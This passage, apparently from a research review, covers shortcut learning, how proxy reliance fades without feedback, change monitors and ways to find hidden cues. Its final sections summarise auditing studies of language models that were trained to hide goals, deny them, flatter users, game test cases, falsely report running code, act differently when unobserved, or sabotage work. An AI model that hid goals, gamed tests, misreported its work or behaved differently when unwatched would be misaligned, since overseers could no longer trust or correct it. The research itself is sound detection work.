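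Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to complexity. They argue that more parameter settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find the simple rule. Their estimates of each cue's complexity agreed well with the order. But the three listed cues together did not fully account for the networks' performance on faces, which suggests that the networks also used an unlisted cue.

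Finding a stable order may also depend on describing the cues as the learner detects them. In the maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line, apparently because they preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Computer images represent yellow as red plus green, so an agent could find the line through either channel. Agents that differed only in their random seed split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent that used the green channel could choose a green line over a yellow gem and so seem to prefer shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that shrinking the original game's images for the agent made lines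 invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied validity and salience, which they called predictivity and availability. They generated artificial cases with two hidden features: a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and a shortcut that was no more predictive and usually less so. They encoded both features in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more salient by scaling up its part of the code. They then trained networks on 3,200 cases and compared the networks' reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier.

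When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more salient one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones. The linear result is consistent with the 80% share calculated above, which applies to duplicate features. Hermann and colleagues' features were not duplicates, so a linear network could find a single best set of weights, whatever the scaling.

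Their mathematical analysis suggests how validity and salience trade off. In an approximation to a wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a · μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the less valid feature would need only about 1.24 times the amplification to have the greater influence. The analysis establishes which feature has more influence, but not how much more.

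*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition for a linear model in which the intended cue is always right. The proxy dominates early learning if its strength times its correlation with the label exceeds the intended cue's strength. A proxy that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of .8 with a balanced two-way label, so it would have to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended cue to dominate.

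Hermann and colleagues also tested a standard image network on photographs of birds against land or water. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, but as the background became more predictive, it affected the network far more than it would an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing parts of the background or its colour, made the network more accurate when the background was misleading. Designers may therefore be able to reduce reliance on a proxy by making it less salient, even if they can't reduce its validity.

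The training algorithm can also affect which cue a learner relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two algorithms on images of handwritten digits that also contain a pixel that gives away the label. Standard gradient descent learned the dominant feature first, so it did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was dominant. Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features more evenly, did better when the pixel was bright. A ranking of cues by salience measured with one algorithm may therefore be wrong for another.

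### Does scale change the order?

The best evidence that salience matters in reinforcement learning of language models comes from a small model, GPT-2. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained it to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the proxy was the word "review" before the rating.

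Cruz and colleagues first measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from the model. They then trained GPT-2 on prompts that contained either both features or neither. Models did better on distinguishing cases when the target feature was easier to detect relative to the proxy. For the easiest target features, the models needed no distinguishing cases in training to do well when only the proxy was present. For three harder ones, such cases had to make up about 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Differences in salience might help explain why CoinRun agents needed so few displaced coins while agents in the corner maze needed more displaced cheese.

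More training data could also help a learner move beyond a simple proxy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the data in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and its errors. A more complex rule is better only when it saves more bits on errors than it adds to the description of the rule. Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a proxy that is right 98% of the time. Recording the proxy's errors takes about 0.14 bits per case, so the intended rule becomes the better choice after roughly 7,000 cases. If the proxy is never wrong in training, no amount of data makes the intended rule the better choice. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks adopted features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark.

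Pretraining may change which cues are salient. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports on the standard version of RoBERTa, a language model, and on versions pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The models were then trained further on ambiguous examples, from which they could learn either a superficial rule or a grammatical one. They preferred grammatical rules only after extensive pretraining. *Think Twice* (2023) likewise finds that, with some exceptions, models with more parameters and pretraining data relied less on misleading features in question answering.

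Much larger models still learn shortcuts. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reject a correct sum and then give the same sum as the correction. GPT-5.1 answered a simple list of weather conditions with computer code, apparently because the list repeated the word "if". Murray and colleagues trace similar failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental correlations in its post-training examples. All seven models they tested, including leading commercial ones, applied behaviours in the wrong context. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes how language models also rely on links between sentence structure and subject matter. This reliance could be used to get around the models' refusals.

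These results do not show that large models follow the same order of salience as small ones. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods with misleading correlations in 10% or 90% of the data. Models often did worse at 90%, but not always, and no method was best on every task.

When a model learns from examples in a prompt, it may favor cues in yet another order. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) point out that measures of how easily a model can extract a feature don't straightforwardly apply to this kind of learning. Qiao found overshadowing roughly in proportion to salience in several simplified forms of attention, but not in the standard softmax form.

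### An order for testing

A tester with a list of possible proxies can use these findings to decide which to test first. The most urgent are those that almost always agreed with the target in training and are easy to detect, such as a large background, a colour or a fixed phrase. If the system doesn't use the first candidate, or if designers remove it from the training data, the next most salient cue is worth testing, as the switch from colour to size in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment suggests. Testing should continue even after one cue is found to matter, because learners often rely on more than one.

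The order will be rough, partly because most measures of complexity are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish one network design from another, as *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes. Salience is also hard to measure separately from validity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the correct label, and the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another. Calling a cue salient only because a model relied on it also risks circular reasoning.

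An experiment on large models could avoid this by first measuring salience, meaning how easily each cue can be read from a model's internal states, across several sizes of one open model family. Researchers would publish a predicted order of the cues, then plant pairs of them in the training data for a new task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a similar method. It plants a signal that agrees with the answer during training and stops agreeing at test, then counts how often the model's answer follows the signal.

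An experiment to separate salience from validity would have to use each cue as the target in some runs and as the proxy in others. The two cues would disagree in anywhere from zero to perhaps 10% of training cases. The researchers would repeat every run with several random seeds, use both supervised and reinforcement learning, and measure reliance with matched edits. If the published order predicted reliance for new pairs of cues at every model size, testers could use it on large models with some confidence. If it predicted reliance only within one model size, they would need to measure salience again for each model. If cues that looked equally salient alone became unequal in pairs, as Edgell and colleagues found with students, measuring cues one at a time would not be enough.

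## Whether reliance fades when a cue loses its validity

A proxy that a system drops after a few mistakes does far less harm than one it keeps for years. If reliance faded quickly, designers could count on early failures in use to expose the proxy and correct it. Psychologists have studied how quickly people stop relying on a cue by changing cue validities partway through an experiment. People usually adapt, though often slowly. But the experimenters usually told them the right answer after every trial, and a deployed AI system may never receive that feedback.

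### People whose cues changed

Holzworth's bibliography also includes the early experiments on changing validities. In 1965, Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 29 nurses predict a value from three cues over 200 trials. For the first 100 trials, the correct weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the nurses' own weights were in the right order within 20 trials. The researchers then changed the correct weights to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The nurses' weights began to shift, but were not in the right order until the third block of 20 trials.

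Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha (1973) tested 180 undergraduates with a single cue. For some, its validity fell from .895 to .634, and for others it rose from .634 to .895. Before the change, people's predictions followed the cue about as closely as its validity warranted. After its validity fell, their predictions followed it much too closely, and after its validity rose, they did not follow it closely enough. The results did not depend systematically on how much the researchers told people about the change or on how many trials came before it.

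Lindberg and Brehmer (1976) found a more mixed pattern in two experiments with 56 students. People kept the slope of their predictions (how much a prediction changed when the cue changed). This was sensible because the experiments changed the cue's validity by changing the amount of noise, which need not change the best slope. People remained about as inconsistent as before when validity rose, but apparently became less consistent in proportion when it fell, so they did not simply keep their old habits the way Dudycha's students seemed to.

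Other experiments show that the kind of change matters. Summers (1969) gave 120 undergraduates a three-cue task and changed the cues, the rule or both. How far performance first dropped and how quickly it recovered depended on what had changed. Ruffner and Muchinsky (1978) asked 96 students to predict final exam results, and changed the cues' validities while keeping the task equally predictable. People did best when the cues were equally valid, especially after a change they expected. Group discussion helped only when the validities had changed.

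When Andersson and Brehmer (1977) reversed the correlations between cues and target, students who had learned the old task did worse on the new one than people who were starting fresh. Reliance on a cue also doesn't seem to fade just because time passes. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) retested 144 undergraduates up to a week after they had learned to use a cue and found no sign of forgetting.

People can get better at adapting, however. Castellan and Swaine (1977) changed the validities each day for five days, and their 27 subjects adjusted faster as the days went on, at least when the cues' effects were additive. A learner that has experienced only one set of validities may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a more experienced learner would adapt.

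### Models of relearning

*Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) examined relearning trial by trial in three experiments. People responded to both abrupt and gradual changes in the relation between cues and outcomes, and there was no evidence that they adapted to the two in qualitatively different ways. They also had good insight into what they had learned, although earlier researchers had described learning in such tasks as unconscious.

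Speekenbrink and Shanks then compared local models, in which a person predicts an outcome by recalling similar cases, with global models, in which the person learns a general relation between the cues and the outcome. A local learner might correct its mistakes about a proxy only in cases like those where it made them. The local Associative Learning Model and the global Bayesian Linear Filter both fitted the results of the first two experiments. The third experiment, designed to distinguish them, gave more support to global models. Speekenbrink and Shanks also proposed a new model to explain why some people gave one cue less weight when another was more valid.

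Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019), in *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, asked 51 people to judge how many small animals a cartoon figure had caught. The figures varied in four cues, such as nose size, each scored from 0 to 5 (x₁ to x₄). For the first 200 trials the correct answer was 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. For the next 200 it was 4x₃ + 6x₄, so the two cues that had mattered most no longer affected the answer. The researchers had told participants that the task might change, but not when.

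Average error fell from 9.1 in the first 25 trials to 6.2 just before the rule changed, then jumped to 10.6 and ended at 7.4. The higher final error may not mean that people learned the second rule less well, because the correct answers also varied more under that rule. If the features were independent and evenly distributed, always answering 25 would give an average error of about 9.4 under the first rule and 12.3 under the second. Compared with these rough baselines, people on average learned the second rule about as well as the first, but some adapted quickly and others never improved.

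Hoffmann and colleagues used these judgments to test extensions of the delta rule, which has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

Δw = λ · x · (y − ŷ)

Here x is the cue's value, y the correct answer, ŷ the learner's answer and λ the learning rate. In one extension, the learning rate declined with experience. In another, each cue had its own learning rate, which rose if the cue's weight had recently been changing. The third limited the total size of the weights. With a limit of 1, for example, updated weights of .5, .5, .25 and .25 would each lose .125.

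The version with a limit on total weight best fit most people's judgments, including those after the change. In this version, an old cue can lose weight partly because a new one gains it. The limit need not have prevented full relearning here, since the correct weights added up to 10 under both rules. The plain delta rule fit less well. In an earlier experiment without a change, its average error in reproducing people's judgments was almost twice that of a regression refitted to a moving window of 50 trials.

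### Sudden changes and slow drift

More recent experiments suggest that people can distinguish sudden changes from slow drift. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, people rotated a paddle around a ring to catch the next beam from a star. The average direction of the beams jumped occasionally for one group of 30 people and drifted a little on every trial for another group of 30. The researchers calculated the learning rate on each trial by dividing the paddle's movement by the distance between its old position and the new beam.

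When the direction could jump, large errors sharply raised people's learning rate. When it drifted, people gave small and large errors more similar weight. Both patterns make sense because a large error is good evidence of a jump but is less informative about a process that is always moving. The researchers compared people with an ideal Bayesian learner, but one of the paper's reviewers questioned part of that comparison because the model often left the paddle still after a small error, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would almost always move it slightly.

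This seems to conflict with Speekenbrink and Shanks's finding that people adapted to abrupt and gradual change in similar ways, but the tasks were quite different. People in the paddle task saw noisy values of the quantity they had to track, and the researchers had explained beforehand how it could change. In a task with several cues, a person who makes a large error must also work out which cue caused it.

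People also adjust their learning rates to other features of a task. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* reports that 96 people adjusted their learning rates after sudden changes. Their estimates correlated with an ideal learner's at .96 when they tracked a magnitude and .80 when they tracked a probability. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, people predicted where crabs would appear around an island and learned to use different learning rates in different places.

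### How long fading takes

The delta rule describes people only roughly, but it shows how strongly fading depends on feedback. Suppose a learner starts with a weight of 1 on a proxy that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often and has just lost all its validity. On average, each trial with feedback removes a share λ of the remaining weight, where λ is the learning rate, so (1 − λ)ⁿ is left after n such trials. With λ = .05, reliance halves in about 14 trials and falls by 90% in about 45.

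The table compares three learning rates. The last column gives the weight's long-run standard deviation around its proper value of zero, √(λ/(2 − λ)), assuming that the correct answers are now pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Learning rate | Trials with feedback to halve reliance | Trials with feedback to remove 90% | Cases to halve reliance if 1% bring feedback | Lasting variation in the weight |
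|---|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 3 | 10 | 310 | .33 |
| .05 | 14 | 45 | 1,350 | .16 |
| .005 | 138 | 459 | 13,800 | .05 |

A fast learner drops the proxy quickly but keeps reacting to noise. Experiments on people show a similar problem. In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave students information about how a task worked, and also told some of them the correct answer after every trial. The extra feedback made those students perform worse.

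By the same arithmetic, the nurses' slow adjustment after the change doesn't show that they had become slower learners, because their weights had to change more the second time to reach the right order. Under the delta rule, with uncorrelated cues and correct weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the weights of a learner starting from zero are in the right order almost at once. After the change, a learner that has fully learned the old weights must halve its reliance on the first cue before the order is right again. The nurses took between 40 and 60 trials, which implies a learning rate of roughly .01 to .02.

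A learner that weights all its past cases equally adjusts more slowly. After 200 trials in which the proxy was perfect, it needs another 200 with feedback to halve its reliance, and after a million it needs another million. Dudycha's students did not behave like this, since the number of trials before the change made no systematic difference.

Bayesian filters offer a compromise, though they still need outcomes to learn from. They estimate each weight and its uncertainty, and can allow for changes in the true weights. For instance, if the true weight drifts by about .05 per trial and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best long-run learning rate for this one-cue task is about .05. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) develops such methods for neural networks, including ways to handle changing conditions, outliers and very large numbers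 of weights.

### When mistakes bring no correction

Developers often freeze a model's weights after training. The delta rule's learning rate is then zero, so reliance built into those weights never fades. The model can still adjust to information in its prompt or memory, but it may not. For example, the agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order did not adjust to its penalties.

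Continued learning can also come too late, as it did for the tree-chopping agent when the trees could go extinct. A half-life of 14 trials is too slow if the first mistake is irreversible.

Feedback may also depend on what the learner chooses to do. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 214 adults to decide which cartoon bees to approach. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point, and approaching a dangerous one lost three. At first, a combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings, marked the dangerous bees. Half of the participants found out whether each bee was friendly or dangerous even when they avoided it, and the others found out only when they approached it.

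Many people in the group with limited feedback settled on a simpler rule, such as avoiding every bee with two legs. They stayed safe but missed the honey from friendly two-legged bees. After 64 trials, Lee and colleagues changed the dangerous combination, for example to two legs and double wings. Twenty-one people had a rule that made them avoid all the bees affected by the change. None of them noticed it, and 19 still used the same rule at the end, 96 trials later. Of those who had learned the full two-feature rule under the same limited feedback, 69% did notice.

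The avoiders could not detect the change from their scores, because someone who approached only six-legged bees earned 8 points in every block of 16 trials, before and after the change. Someone who used the correct rule could earn 12. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues led people to expect a change, but this did not reduce the blindness.

A lender that rejects applicants because of a proxy is in much the same position, since it never learns which of them would have repaid. One remedy is to accept a few at random. In the bee task, trying an avoided bee lost one point on average, because half of the avoided bees gave a point and half took three away. Someone who discovered the new rule after 12 tries would make up the lost points in three blocks. In lending or medicine, the losses would be larger and some would fall on other people.

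Feedback can also come from the proxy itself. If the people who correct an AI-text detector also think that formal writing must come from an AI, their corrections will teach it the stereotype that Laubrock suspected in language models. Suppose a proportion p of the feedback repeats the proxy and the rest reports the target, which no longer varies with the proxy. Under the delta rule, the average change in the weight is

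λ(p − w)

Reliance settles at p, the share of feedback that comes from the proxy. If p is .75, reliance falls from 1 to .75 and stays there, however long the system keeps learning.

Random errors in feedback do less harm than this because they tend to cancel out, but they still do some. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) found that people performed worse when their feedback contained more error, mainly because they applied what they knew less consistently. There was also some evidence that what people learned from more accurate feedback was more stable.

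### Asking for help and watching for change

A system could also stop and ask a person when conditions look unfamiliar. In 2024, Tu Trinh and colleagues tested several rules for when a CoinRun agent should ask a supervisor for help. Help consistently improved performance, but under rules based on its internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. There is no obvious reason why an agent that has learned to ignore the coin would register a displaced coin as unfamiliar. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' avoiders had no reason to suspect that the bees had changed.

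A separate monitor can detect a change that the agent misses, because even without knowing the target it can record how often two cues disagree. Suppose a proxy and the intended cue disagree in 2% of cases in training and 10% in use. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the cues disagree in at least 6 of a batch of 100 cases, it will detect the increase in about 94% of batches. If the rate is still 2%, it will raise a false alarm in about 1.5% of batches. The designers must have listed both cues, though, and the alarm doesn't show which one the system follows.

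No such monitor can detect a change in how the cues relate to the target if the cues themselves look the same. A recession, for example, might make savings a worse guide to whether loan applicants will repay without changing how much they have saved. The system's confidence may not help either. Mohammad and Younis found that misleading text left models confident in wrong answers.

Detecting this kind of change requires some true labels. If a system's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, checking 100 cases and raising an alarm at 6 errors gives the same odds as before. If people can check only 1% of cases, the system will handle about 10,000 before they have checked 100. The checked cases should be a random sample, because complaints and visible failures would miss mistakes that nobody notices.

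Someone then has to decide whether an alarm reflects a real change. In 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu proposed that people pay too much attention to the latest signal and too little to the system that produced it. They predicted that people would overreact when conditions are stable and signals are noisy, and underreact when conditions change often and signals are precise. Their experiments fitted this pattern.

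Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, tested whether practice removes the problem. Their 240 participants watched a computer draw red and blue balls from a mostly red bin. The computer could switch permanently to a mostly blue bin at any draw, and participants estimated the probability that it already had. The researchers told them how often switches occurred and how strongly a blue ball indicated the second bin.

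Suppose the first two balls are blue. If a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue bin and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, the probability that the bin has switched is .17. If a blue ball is nine times as likely to come from the blue bin and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, the probability is about .97. (Li and colleagues give .92, the value for a 10% chance.) A person who answered .60 both times would overreact in the first case and underreact in the second.

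Each person completed 20 rounds under the same conditions and saw after each round when the switch had happened. Average earnings rose only from 84.2% to 86.6% of what an ideal Bayesian would have earned. The pattern of over- and underreaction weakened but persisted. If people who monitor AI systems show the same pattern, they would tend to overreact to false alarms from a stable system and respond too little to clear warnings from one whose conditions change often.

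### Measuring fading directly

A study of whether reliance fades in AI systems would have to vary the feedback as well as the cue's validity. Researchers could train CoinRun agents until they relied on location, then place the coin at random while the agents continued to learn. Some agents would receive the true reward in every level, some in 1% of levels and some never. Others would be rewarded for reaching the right-hand end, so their feedback would come from the proxy. The researchers would also vary how long the agents had trained before the change.

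Researchers would freeze a copy of each agent at regular intervals and measure its reliance on the proxy with matched edits to the coin's position. The score alone would not be enough, because an agent can raise it by avoiding hazards better while still ignoring the coin. If reliance fell by about the same proportion for each level with true reward, however long the agent had trained, designers could estimate how much feedback they would need to correct a proxy. If longer training made reliance more persistent, estimates from small experiments would be too low for heavily trained systems.

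Finally, the researchers should return the coin to the right-hand end for a while and then move it again. If the agent quickly went back to ignoring the coin, it would have kept some of its old reliance, even if that reliance had seemed to disappear. The same design would work for language models. Researchers could plant a phrase as the proxy, then train the model further on examples where the phrase no longer predicts the right answer.

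## Whether an unsuspected cue can be found before it fails

Researchers who plant a phrase in training data can measure how reliance on it fades because they know which phrase to track. Policy capturing and matched edits also start from a list of known cues. But the designers of a real system may not know that some feature never varied in training, so their list may omit the most important proxy. They need a way to detect that the list is incomplete, and then a way to find the missing cues.

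### A warning from the lens model equation

The C term can provide such a sign, because it is the correlation between the parts of the target and the responses that the listed cues leave unexplained. Suppose the listed cues predict both only moderately (R_e = .6 and R_s = .6) and the two sets of predictions match well (G = .9), but achievement is .80. The listed cues account for .9 × .6 × .6, or .324, of that. The remaining .476 must come from the second term of the equation, in which both square roots are .8:

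C = (.80 − .324) / (.8 × .8) ≈ .74

Without C, even perfect matching would have given an achievement of only .36. C averaged .05 in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, so a value of .74 would stand out.

Such a high C could come from an unlisted cue or from nonlinear use of the listed ones. For example, if the target and the responses both depend only on whether two listed cues match, the linear regressions can explain none of the variance, in which case C equals achievement.

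To tell these explanations apart, an investigator can add squares and products of the listed cues to both regressions, or fit a more flexible model, and recalculate C on new cases. If C falls to about zero, nonlinear use of the listed cues is enough to explain its original value. If C stays high, an unlisted cue is more likely, although the model may still not be flexible enough. A more direct test is to collect cases with identical values on every listed cue. A system that uses only those cues will respond to all these cases alike, apart from random variation. If its responses differ consistently and follow the target, it must be using another cue, and comparing the cases with the highest and lowest responses may help identify it.

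A low C is much less informative. In the earlier two-cue example, suppose the investigator lists only the intended cue and the judge uses only the proxy, which copies the intended cue in 98% of cases and is random in the rest. R_e is .90, R_s is .98 and G is 1. Their product, .882, equals the judge's achievement, so C is zero. The residuals are uncorrelated because the proxy adds no information about the target beyond what the intended cue provides. The only clue is that R_s is slightly below 1. That would suggest a missing cue in a simple system that always gives the same response to the same input, but few neural networks are simple enough for a regression to predict perfectly.

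### Generating a list of suspects

A language model can propose cues that people haven't thought of. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one read training examples without their labels and suggest surface patterns, each written as code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that were associated with the same label in two parts of the data. They then checked whether a classifier gave that label too often to texts that had the pattern but a different correct label. Finally, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

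They first applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, with the same result in three training runs. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither classifier relied on it. As a control, they tested 13 patterns made up of words that express the sentiment of film reviews. Removing these words while keeping the sentiment had no significant effect, so the last step raised no false alarms in this control, which used only one training run.

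Other researchers had already documented the main biases in the sentence task, so the language model's training data may have described them. In a harder test, on online comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked, all but men and women. The top ten single words from a simpler statistical method were all insults and covered none of the groups.

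The method can't find cues that are hard to express as code, such as topic or style. It also has trouble with a proxy that never failed in training, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun, because one step needs examples in which the pattern and its label disagree. An optional filter also discards patterns that occur in too large a share of a class, on the assumption that they define the class.

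Similar methods search inside image classifiers. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) divides a model's internal activity into candidate concepts and uses gradients to flag suspect ones, without labels for the bias. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent views chest X-rays that highlight where one internal feature is most active, and rates how likely that feature is to be a misleading cue. The classifier was meant to detect a collapsed lung, but every positive case in its training data also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The agent's instructions mention drains, so even a perfect result would not show that the agent could find a cue nobody suspected.

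### Predictors that disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) also uses chest drains as an example. Its method, DivDis, doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. It trains several predictors that agree on the labelled training data but differ on new, unlabelled data, then uses a little extra information to choose between them.

The predictors, called heads, share most of one neural network. Training minimizes

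Σᵢ (error of head i on labelled data) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ (penalty for head i)

I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The λs set the weight of each term, and the last term discourages a head from giving every new case the same label. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answers while using the same feature. After training, a person labels the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the most correct answers is kept.

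Lee, Yao and Finn tested this on bird photographs, using training images that all showed a waterbird over water or a land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Applying only the selection step to the ordinary ensemble gave 36.0%, so the improvement depended on training the heads to differ. Sixteen labels were enough to choose the better head, and in another task one was enough. On photographs of celebrities' faces, where the correlation was incomplete, DivDis scored only 55.0%. A rival method scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using the worst group's accuracy, but 40.6% when they tuned it using only the average.

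The unlabelled data must contain cases where the target and the proxy disagree. Suppose each is positive half the time, and one head follows the target while the other follows the proxy. If the two cues never disagree in the unlabelled data, the mutual information between the heads is 1 bit, the same as if both heads followed the same cue. It falls to .92 bits if they disagree in 1% of cases, .53 if they disagree in 10%, and zero if they disagree in half. When disagreements are rare, assigning the two cues to different heads therefore lowers the mutual information only slightly, and it may be easier to make the heads differ in some irrelevant way. With only two heads and several possible proxies, both heads might also follow proxies.

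Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea, concept extrapolation, to the CoinRun agent. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training and produced two hypotheses: that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end, or that it was for getting the coin. A person could then look at a high-scoring image for each hypothesis and choose the intended reward.

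The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the hypothesis a human had chosen, and then got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. The agent trained on the chosen hypothesis also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check what produced the two hypotheses. The researchers also already knew that the coin's position was the problem, so the exploration levels included the cases needed to tell the hypotheses apart.

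### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers have tested discovery methods for language models with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective and a person or an AI agent tries to identify it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal features. The model had been trained not to reveal its hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many worrying transcripts that a person then had to review.

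In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or writing programs that handle only the test cases. They also trained the models not to confess to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

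| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Simulated user messages with automatically generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prescribed openings to the model's answers, generated automatically | 51.6 |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9 |
| Steering internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |

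Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Relevant evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right idea. One tool detected internal features related to competitive programming in a model that wrote programs only for the test cases, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty created false leads because it often produced false confessions. A run could include nine wrong guesses and still count as successful. Because every target had a planted behaviour, the benchmark also can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

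In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave searchers an easier problem that closely resembles policy capturing. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named cues, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. The searcher saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the models had not learned to explain themselves, a searcher given only these decisions was right 75.0% of the time. Adding gradient-based estimates of how much each cue affected the output raised this to as much as 79.7%. The estimates helped much more with identifying the cues in the rule, raising a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named cues from 61.6% to 78.4%. Most other tools for examining the models' internals helped little or not at all.

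Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to give false explanations that cited irrelevant cues. A searcher who read these explanations named the irrelevant cues 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Without explanations, every method predicted only about 57% to 61% of decisions correctly when the rules used four cues. Ten decisions are often too few to work out the rule, even when the full list of cues is known.

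Searchers can sometimes detect a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable weights. Their hypothesis was that a model that already has the behaviour will learn to show it openly with fewer changes. They measured this as

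R = (behaviour score after updating some weights) / (behaviour score after updating all of them)

This training separated the model from a clean control for each of five planted behaviours that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do this. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely report having run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights updated, R was .64 for the false reports and 0 for the other two behaviours. But the auditor still has to name the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

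*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test on five models. Two were benign, and three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic without being trained to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, which a human auditor had two hours to examine. The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts. One benign model had also raised suspicion by giving a false report when asked to monitor another system. Two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because even an auditor who wrongly accused 78% of benign models would clear both about 5% of the time.

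### What behaviour in training cannot settle

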